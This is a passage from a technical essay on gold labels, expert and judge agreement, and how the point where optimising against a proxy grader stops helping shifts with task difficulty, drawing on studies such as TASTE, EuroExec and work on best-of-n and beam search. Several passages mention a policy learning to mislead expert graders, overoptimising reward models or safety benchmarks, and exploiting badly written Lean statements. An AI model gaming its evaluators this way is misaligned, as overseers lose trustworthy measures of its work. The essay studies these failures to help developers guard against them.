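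The formula also assumes that errors are random and equally common at every checkpoint. If the policy learns to write answers that mislead the experts, their approval can rise while quality falls. Buying more labels then reduces the random error but doesn't correct the wrong conclusion.

### Agreement between experts is not accuracy

On tasks without an answer key, researchers usually can't measure q, so they report how often experts agree. If two experts are each right with probability q and make independent errors, they agree with probability

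A = q² + (1 − q)²

Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (2q − 1)², where A is the rate at which experts agree and q is the probability that each is right. Under these assumptions, 77% agreement would mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and the developer would need 1.9 times as many labels as with perfect verdicts. Treating the 77% as each expert's accuracy would raise that figure to 3.4 times.

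The independence assumption may well be false. When two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so at 77% agreement their average accuracy can't be higher than 88.5%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because experts with the same training can make the same mistake.

In *EuroExec*, experts agreed on how to rank two answers to the same question only about two-thirds of the time. A language model judge agreed with individual experts more often, in almost three-quarters of comparisons. The organisers argue that this higher agreement is misleading because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. Its scores for the best and worst models were 1.82 points apart on the five-point rubric, compared with 1.10 for the experts' scores.

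Another explanation is that the judge is more consistent than any one expert. Random errors by either expert can make two experts disagree, whereas a perfectly consistent judge adds none. The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, and a developer looking for a turning point needs the direction of a change more than its exact size. But a consistent judge can still make the same mistake repeatedly, and EuroExec tested only one judge, on models that nobody had optimised for its scores.

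### Expert judgment of research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build reliable gold labels for a task where experts often disagree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

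Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher on judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after it, but these made up only 18% of the comparisons after discussion.

The finished benchmark uses a stricter filter, keeping a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference is the gold label. The filter left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The work took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly one hour per pair kept.

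Even the 77% is uncertain. For many pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. The figure is 83% for the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both. The filtering also limits the labels to cases where an expert saw a clear difference, and checkpoints near a turning point are likely to produce many pairs without a clear difference.

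The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how well a technique would work, or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
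| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which more time and clearer writing could fix. Disagreements about what an experiment would show are harder to settle, because someone may have to run it. Disagreements about how to weigh different qualities may never be resolved, since two researchers can know the same facts and still value novelty differently. In those cases, the developer has to decide whose judgment to use as ground truth.

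Language models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. None of the other leading models in the study did clearly better than guessing.

Part of the problem is that the models used a different standard from the researchers. Baig and colleagues told both not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. According to the online summary of *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched fewer than a third of the labels on the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. A judge with this bias does worse than chance on some comparisons,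 and collecting more judge scores wouldn't help.

Readers of the summary also objected to the comparison with people, because the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not, and because about ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered opinion. One of the study's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first. The second objection also applies to the gold labels, since researchers with a day for each proposal might have reached different verdicts.

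### Hard work that is cheap to check

A task can be very hard to do but easy to check, and mathematics is the clearest example. With the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Nobody has to understand the idea behind the proof to know that it is valid. The check is quick, takes almost no expert time and is almost never wrong.

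In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture held that, on a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of faces. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The disproof was nevertheless easy to check, and labelling it as right or wrong took far less effort than labelling a business memo would.

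People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a model optimised to get proofs past Lean could otherwise exploit a badly written statement. But one expert check of the statement serves every attempted proof, so more attempts don't require more expert work. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving.

Some research on AI is almost as easy to check. Sherburn gave models eight difficult, open-ended research problems where the quality of the final result could be measured. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing time. The study's 24 experts attempted the tasks to provide a baseline and did not have to grade the models' work.

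Anthropic took a similar approach to safety research. Its automated researchers propose a fix for one fault in a language model, train the model for about 30 minutes, measure the result on safety benchmarks, and repeat this many times. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks can be used to measure whether a fix works. On tasks that are harder to supervise, people could misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its errors. But a safety benchmark is still a proxy, and an agent that can test hundreds of ideas against it can overoptimise it.

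Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Both studies here tested AI research, and the difference between Sherburn's results and the two rejected papers fits this pattern. But the rejected papers came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Two projects are also weak evidence for a trend, and their reviewers knew the papers came from an AI.

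Such a gap is plausible because developers can train models directly on tasks whose results are easy to check reliably, and can measure whether the training worked. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors expects research judgment to improve by default where results are easy to verify, but is unsure how much this will improve judgment in other research. If it carries over poorly, developers will have the fewest gold labels for the tasks where their models most need correction.

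The two kinds of work often occur in the same project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed all the engineering without human help, and automatic checks can confirm much of that work. The agents failed at judging which evidence would answer the question, when to abandon an approach, and when the result was good enough to publish.

### Helping people judge

The main response to the shortage of gold labels is assisted judging, in which AI systems help people judge outputs better. In one approach, a model writes a critique of an output and a person checks each alleged fault, which is usually easier than finding the faults unaided. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute. A third approach splits a task into parts that people or programs can check separately.

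If assistance improved verdicts enough to raise q from 0.77 to 0.87, the developer would need about half as many. But if reading the critiques or the debate also doubled the time for each verdict, the total time would be about the same.

Splitting the verdict into parts made graders agree more in *EuroExec*. The correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was 0.29 with a general rubric and 0.52 with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements for a good answer. A developer who wanted an average score with a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, would need about ten graders using the rubric or about four using the checklist.

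However, an expert has to write each checklist, and graders who agree about its items may all overlook a serious problem that isn't on it. A policy optimised against checklists will learn to satisfy their items, so the checklists need the same protection from reuse as any other gold evaluator.

The evidence on critiques is harder to interpret. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The AI reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. That was the right verdict on these two papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached it too. A proper test would also need to check whether the reviewers recognise good papers.

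In *TASTE*, discussion between people improved agreement only for judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's verdicts with those of researchers outside the discussion. This is a sensible precaution, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. Debate, a related method, carries a similar risk because a skilled model might win the argument for a false answer.

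A developer needs questions with known answers to test whether assistance improves accuracy. Detecting an increase from 77% to 85% would take about 370 such questions with assistance and another 370 without it. On the tasks where people most need help, those answers may not exist. In practice, the developer can instead use questions that experts can already settle, hide the answers, and test whether less expert judges reach them with assistance. The developer then has to assume that help that works on those questions will also work on harder ones.

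## Whether limits found on easy tasks hold on hard ones

Labelling hard tasks is expensive, so a developer may want to find the turning point on easy tasks and use the same limit on hard ones. People often run together three claims when they defend this plan:

1. A model trained on easy tasks does well on hard ones.
2. An evaluator trained on easy tasks judges hard ones well.
3. The turning point found on easy tasks applies to hard ones.

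The plan depends on the last claim, which evidence for the other two does not establish. Suppose a reward model trained on school algebra correctly ranks 80% of pairs of olympiad solutions. It has learned something that carries over to harder problems, but if most of its mistakes are among the olympiad solutions it scores highest, best-of-n will select them, and the turning point could come after 10 draws instead of 1,000.

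### Models trained on easy tasks

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. They tested both on hard questions and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The three terms are accuracies on the hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none. If a model scores 50% with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap.

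On four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to university physics, training on easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement gained by training on hard ones. The result held for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and for several kinds of training, including putting about ten worked examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that the models already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that easy examples bring it out as well as hard ones do. They add that labels for hard questions are less reliable, since experts can get as many as 40% of questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics. Easy training can therefore give better results than hard training on the same budget.

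Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and some models did worse than they had without training.

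The two studies define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each dataset. They fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and estimated every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. The resulting difficulties had little to do with the human measures. The closest match was a correlation of 0.56 with the length of the answer in a set of competition mathematics problems. On those same problems, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. Many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may therefore not have been especially hard for a language model.

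The studies also differ in how finely they divide difficulty and in which models they start with. Hase and colleagues compared two broad groups, such as word problems with two or three steps and those with six or more. Kordi and colleagues used ten narrow groups, which allow much larger gaps in difficulty. The main results from Hase and colleagues come from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a few easy examples can teach such a model what an answer should look like. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, which had less of this kind of improvement left to gain. The conclusions overlap more than the titles suggest, because Hase and colleagues also saw signs that transfer weakens when the gap is large enough.

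Reinforcement learning seems to transfer better from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained a separate model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on hard levels did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones. The models' average accuracies over all five levels were almost identical, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

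All this affects the turning point only indirectly. It changes how often the policy gets hard tasks right, and that rate affects how far a developer can trust the answers a checker accepts.

### Evaluators trained on easy tasks

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 and used them to choose among solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. The reward models scored each step of a solution, its final answer, or both. The main selection method was weighted voting, which adds the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

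Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, and by a larger margin on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels. The reward models had learned something that also applied to harder mathematics.

The gains were less impressive when the reward model guided reinforcement learning. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. Another experiment used repeated rounds of DPO, starting from 14.9% accuracy on hard problems. Accuracy rose to 16.0% when the researchers trained only on easy questions, but fell to 10.7% when they added hard questions, whose solutions only the easy-trained reward model could score. Overoptimisation on hard tasks could cause such a drop, but so could chance, since the drop amounts to about 11 problems out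 of roughly 260. Another reinforcement-learning method showed no such drop.

The experiment also can't show that a stopping point found on easy tasks works on hard ones, because Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. They used gold labels for hard problems to find the limit, even though they had trained the reward model without any.

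Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect overoptimisation. They report best-of-n by difficulty for programming problems, where they trained the reward model only on the introductory level. For the model of 34 billion parameters, the average share of tests passed was:

| Problems | Best of 1 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28.5% | 36.3% | 45.9% |
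| Interview | 14.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| Competition | 4.4% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

On competition problems, the improvement stopped after four draws. But there were only 100 of these problems, and the number the model solved completely still rose, from one with four draws to three with 16. A smaller model kept improving on both measures. With at most 16 draws, there is too little data to locate a turning point at any level.

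### How difficulty lowers the limit for a pass-or-fail checker

As an earlier example showed, an unchanged checker becomes less trustworthy on harder tasks. In general, if a checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and a share p of the policy's attempts is right, then

share of accepted answers that are right = t p / [ t p + f (1 − p) ]

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this gives:

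| Share of attempts that are right (p) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 93% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% |

More attempts can't raise this share on a given task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that makes n attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the checker rejects them all. The chance of submitting a right answer is

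(share of accepted answers that are right) × [ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ ]

where s is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. The chance rises with n towards a ceiling and never falls. At p = 5%, it is about 5% for one attempt and 26% for ten. A developer who counted only right answers would conclude that more attempts always help, while two-thirds of the submitted answers were wrong.

If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, some tasks are too hard to be worth attempting. Let c be the harm from submitting a wrong answer, divided by the benefit of a right one. Submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With this checker, accepted answers meet that 80% threshold when the policy gets at least about 30% of its attempts right. The system should keep trying until the checker accepts an answer on tasks easier than this,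 and should not attempt harder ones.

Most real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose 90% of tasks have p = 60%, the rest have p = 5%, and c = 4. The first few attempts settle most of the easy tasks, so later attempts increasingly go to hard ones, where an accepted answer is probably wrong. The average benefit per task peaks at four attempts, where it is 0.48. If half of the tasks are hard, the average benefit peaks at one attempt, where it is 0.04, and the four-attempt limit that was best for the easier mix does net harm, with an average benefit of −0.21.

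Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used the HumanEval benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the gold evaluator. Each model wrote 200 programs per task, and the researchers calculated the average benefit for different maximum numbers of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best maximum was five or fewer for all four models they show, even though they treated computing as free. When wrong programs did enough harm, the best choice was to make no attempts.

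Stroebl and colleagues give the same explanation as in the example above. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the easy ones dropped out after a few attempts. The best number of attempts therefore depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the checker. It also varied between models for reasons the researchers could not identify. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts, while for the Code Llama models it rose slowly and the best number of attempts was higher.

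### Why ranking can turn later on hard tasks

Difficulty has a less predictable effect when the proxy ranks answers by score instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a formula for when the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one. The formula leaves out the share of attempts that are right, because that share affects only smaller terms.

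A worked example shows what those smaller terms do. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. Numerical calculation gives roughly:

| Task | Attempts that are right | Lead of right answers in average score | Best number of draws | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 1 | 30 | 81% |
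| Hard, same scores | 5% | 1 | 55 | 13% |
| Hard, smaller lead | 5% | 0.5 | 5 | 7% |

If only the share of right attempts falls, the turning point comes after somewhat more draws. Whatever the task, an answer is most likely to be right when it scores about 2.8, and above that score a growing share of answers are wrong. Fewer answers score that high on the hard task, so it takes more draws to reach and pass that score. A limit found on the easy task would therefore be too cautious for the hard one.

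But if right answers on hard tasks also stand out less, the turning point comes much earlier. Halving their lead moves it from about 55 draws to about 5. A developer who used the easy limit of 30 would then be well past it. The direction of the shift depends on how difficulty changes the scores, which the developer can't know without labels on hard tasks. (The catch-up formula gives about 3,000 draws for both of the first two rows, so it is a poor guide to where accuracy peaks.)

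Some evidence suggests that a proxy can stop being trustworthy on easy problems first. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each of 500 MATH problems 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five groups by the share of attempts that were right. They compared best-of-n with beam search, which scores partial solutions, keeps the best few and extends them. Beam search applies more optimization pressure because it uses the proxy at every step.

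On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search overoptimised the proxy, so accuracy fell as the researchers allowed more search. Best-of-n did not show this decline. Search was more useful on harder problems, although extra computing of any kind brought little benefit on the very hardest. One likely reason is that the model already solves most easy problems, so further search can correct few answers and mainly finds flaws in the proxy. On problems the model almost never solves, accuracy is already too low to fall much.

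So the shift can go in the opposite direction from the pass-or-fail case. That result comes from one model and one benchmark, though, and later models behave differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that widening the beam lowered accuracy or did not improve it for most of the newer models tested. For two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two.

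None of these studies uses true labels to locate the turning point separately at several levels of difficulty. A developer would need that measurement before applying a limit found on easy tasks to hard ones. Snell and colleagues come closest, because they had true answers and five difficulty groups, but they were looking for the best use of a computing budget. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed that more search can help but did not establish when it stops helping. The well-known work on overoptimisation does not include a gold curve for every difficulty level.

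Gui and colleagues point out that if easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late, a single curve for all tasks can have several turning points. When this happens, they recommend looking at each group separately.

### The checker's error rates move too

The calculations for a pass-or-fail checker kept the false-accept rate f fixed at 10%, but the rate depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar reanalysed published programs from 17 models on HumanEval, again with the original tests as the checker and the larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rate rose almost perfectly in step with the model's accuracy. A natural explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a short list of tests is more likely to miss.

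Iyengar's result is compatible with the earlier report by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false positives. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 5% of its accepted programs are wrong.

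The strong model's advantage disappears on tasks that are hard for both. If each model is right 5% of the time and the false-accept rates stay the same, 78% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 15% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades the model and moves to harder tasks but keeps the old tests and limit could be far past the turning point without any visible warning.

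Reward models that give scores are easier to correct, because the passing score can be moved. Iyengar used 19 of them to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model. With one fixed passing score, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The large model's answers had scored higher overall, and moving the passing score cancelled the effect. Best-of-n needs no passing score, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL.

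Resetting the threshold takes gold labels, because the developer must know which answers are right. If 5% of answers are right (p = 5%), finding 100 right ones by random labelling takes about 2,000 labels. The result also doesn't show that resetting would cancel the effect of harder tasks, because both models answered the same questions.

Judges' error rates change with the task. On GPQA, Iyengar measured how often a group of eight model judges accepted right and wrong answers to each question. Both rates were correlated with the question's difficulty, at 0.54 and 0.65. The wording leaves unclear whether the rates rise or fall with difficulty, but Iyengar compares the effect to a checker of software patches that was more lenient on easy problems. If judges are stricter on hard questions, the lower false-accept rate offsets some of the harm from having fewer right answers. To offset all of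 it in the earlier example, keeping 93% of accepted answers right as the share of right answers, p, drops from 60% to 5%, the false-accept rate, f, would have to fall from 10% to about 0.35%.

Ignoring this link between judges and difficulty leads to bad forecasts. On GPQA, when the system had 64 answers to choose from, using the majority of nine judge verdicts instead of a single verdict raised accuracy by 4.8 points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10 points, while one that kept each question's own error rates predicted 4.6.

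Adding judges doesn't always help, because judges can share errors, as the reward models in an ensemble can. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and nine verdicts were no better than one on that benchmark.

The best way of choosing an answer also differed between the two benchmarks. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models reached 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, which was worse than using a single verdict. A developer who relied on the MATH-500 results would have chosen the wrong method for GPQA. The benchmarks differ in subject as well as difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence about easy and hard tasks.

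Even an answer key can become less trustworthy as problems get harder. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key. Some solutions skipped essential steps, misused theorems or contained errors that cancelled out. The share of these flawed solutions was higher on harder benchmarks when the best of 256 solutions was chosen from a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. GPT-4o and two open models were poor at spotting the flaws, so a developer could not use them to replace human readers.

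This share would rise with difficulty even if the answer key accepted flawed solutions at a constant rate. As sound solutions become rarer, flawed ones make up more of those that match the key, as in the formula for accepted answers. So the finding doesn't show that the key's false-accept rate depends on difficulty. It does show that, if the developer cares about the reasoning, a gold curve based on final answers will overstate the policy's performance most on the hardest problems.

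### What a pilot on hard tasks has to contain

Since the limit can move in either direction, the developer has to measure it on hard tasks, using a small labelled sample called a pilot. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses between 8 and 64 attempts at each pilot task, along with their gold labels and the checker's verdicts. From these, it estimates how much the tasks vary in difficulty and how often the checker errs, then predicts how successful each possible plan would be. A plan specifies which models to use, how many attempts to make and how strictly to check them.

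On tasks outside the pilot, the plans that SPLIT chose were at most 0.8 percentage points worse than the best plan in hindsight. Its predictions could be several points off, but the error was mostly similar for every plan, so their ranking stayed much the same. The theory doesn't guarantee losses this small. For a pilot of 70 programming tasks, its limit on the loss was 60 points, which is too loose to be useful. That pilot used 32 attempts per task, or 2,240 labels, which automatic tests supplied at almost no cost. Executives needed 50 minutes per verdict to grade long answers, and at that rate the same number of labels would have taken nearly 1,900 hours.

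The pilot's tasks should be as hard as those in the intended use, and the developer should group them by how often the current policy gets them right. The weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found are a good reason not to rely on human ratings of difficulty. Snell and colleagues found that groups based on the model's own success rate predicted the value of extra computing better than the official difficulty levels did. They also tried grouping problems by the proxy's average score, which needs no true labels. That is risky for finding a turning point, because a problem will look easy if the proxy overrates wrong answers to it.

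Pilot tasks need to be numerous as well as hard. In Iyengar's example, a model solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A hundred labels on five tasks could easily miss a group of problems like that, so it is better to label one or two outputs from each of many tasks.

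The pilot should use outputs from the policy the developer intends to release, and should select them by the same method the release will use, at every level of pressure under consideration. Iyengar found that small pilots made up of the oldest software agents badly underestimated what newer agents could solve. The checker's errors also change with the model, so the developer should run a new pilot after an upgrade.

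Most of the labels should go to answers that the checker accepts or scores highest. With 100 labelled accepted answers from different tasks, the developer can estimate the share that are correct to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 93% from 33% but not to compare two similar settings. Collecting 100 labels for each combination of four difficulty groups and three levels of pressure would take 1,200 labels, or about 1,000 hours at 50 minutes each. The developer also needs to label some rejected answers to see whether the checker is rejecting correct ones.

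The labels have to measure what the developer wants. If the reasoning matters, someone has to read it for at least a random sample of the answers that match the answer key. Comparing two settings takes many more labels if the people labeling are often wrong. For training, Hase and colleagues could replace unreliable labels on hard tasks with reliable labels on easy ones, but labels on easy tasks don't show how the proxy behaves on hard tasks.

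The developer should keep some hard tasks out of the pilot and use them once, to check the chosen limit. If the limit works in every difficulty group, the developer can reasonably use it on similar tasks. For tasks too hard for anyone to label, the developer can only extrapolate from the groups that people could label, and the trend across those groups may not continue.
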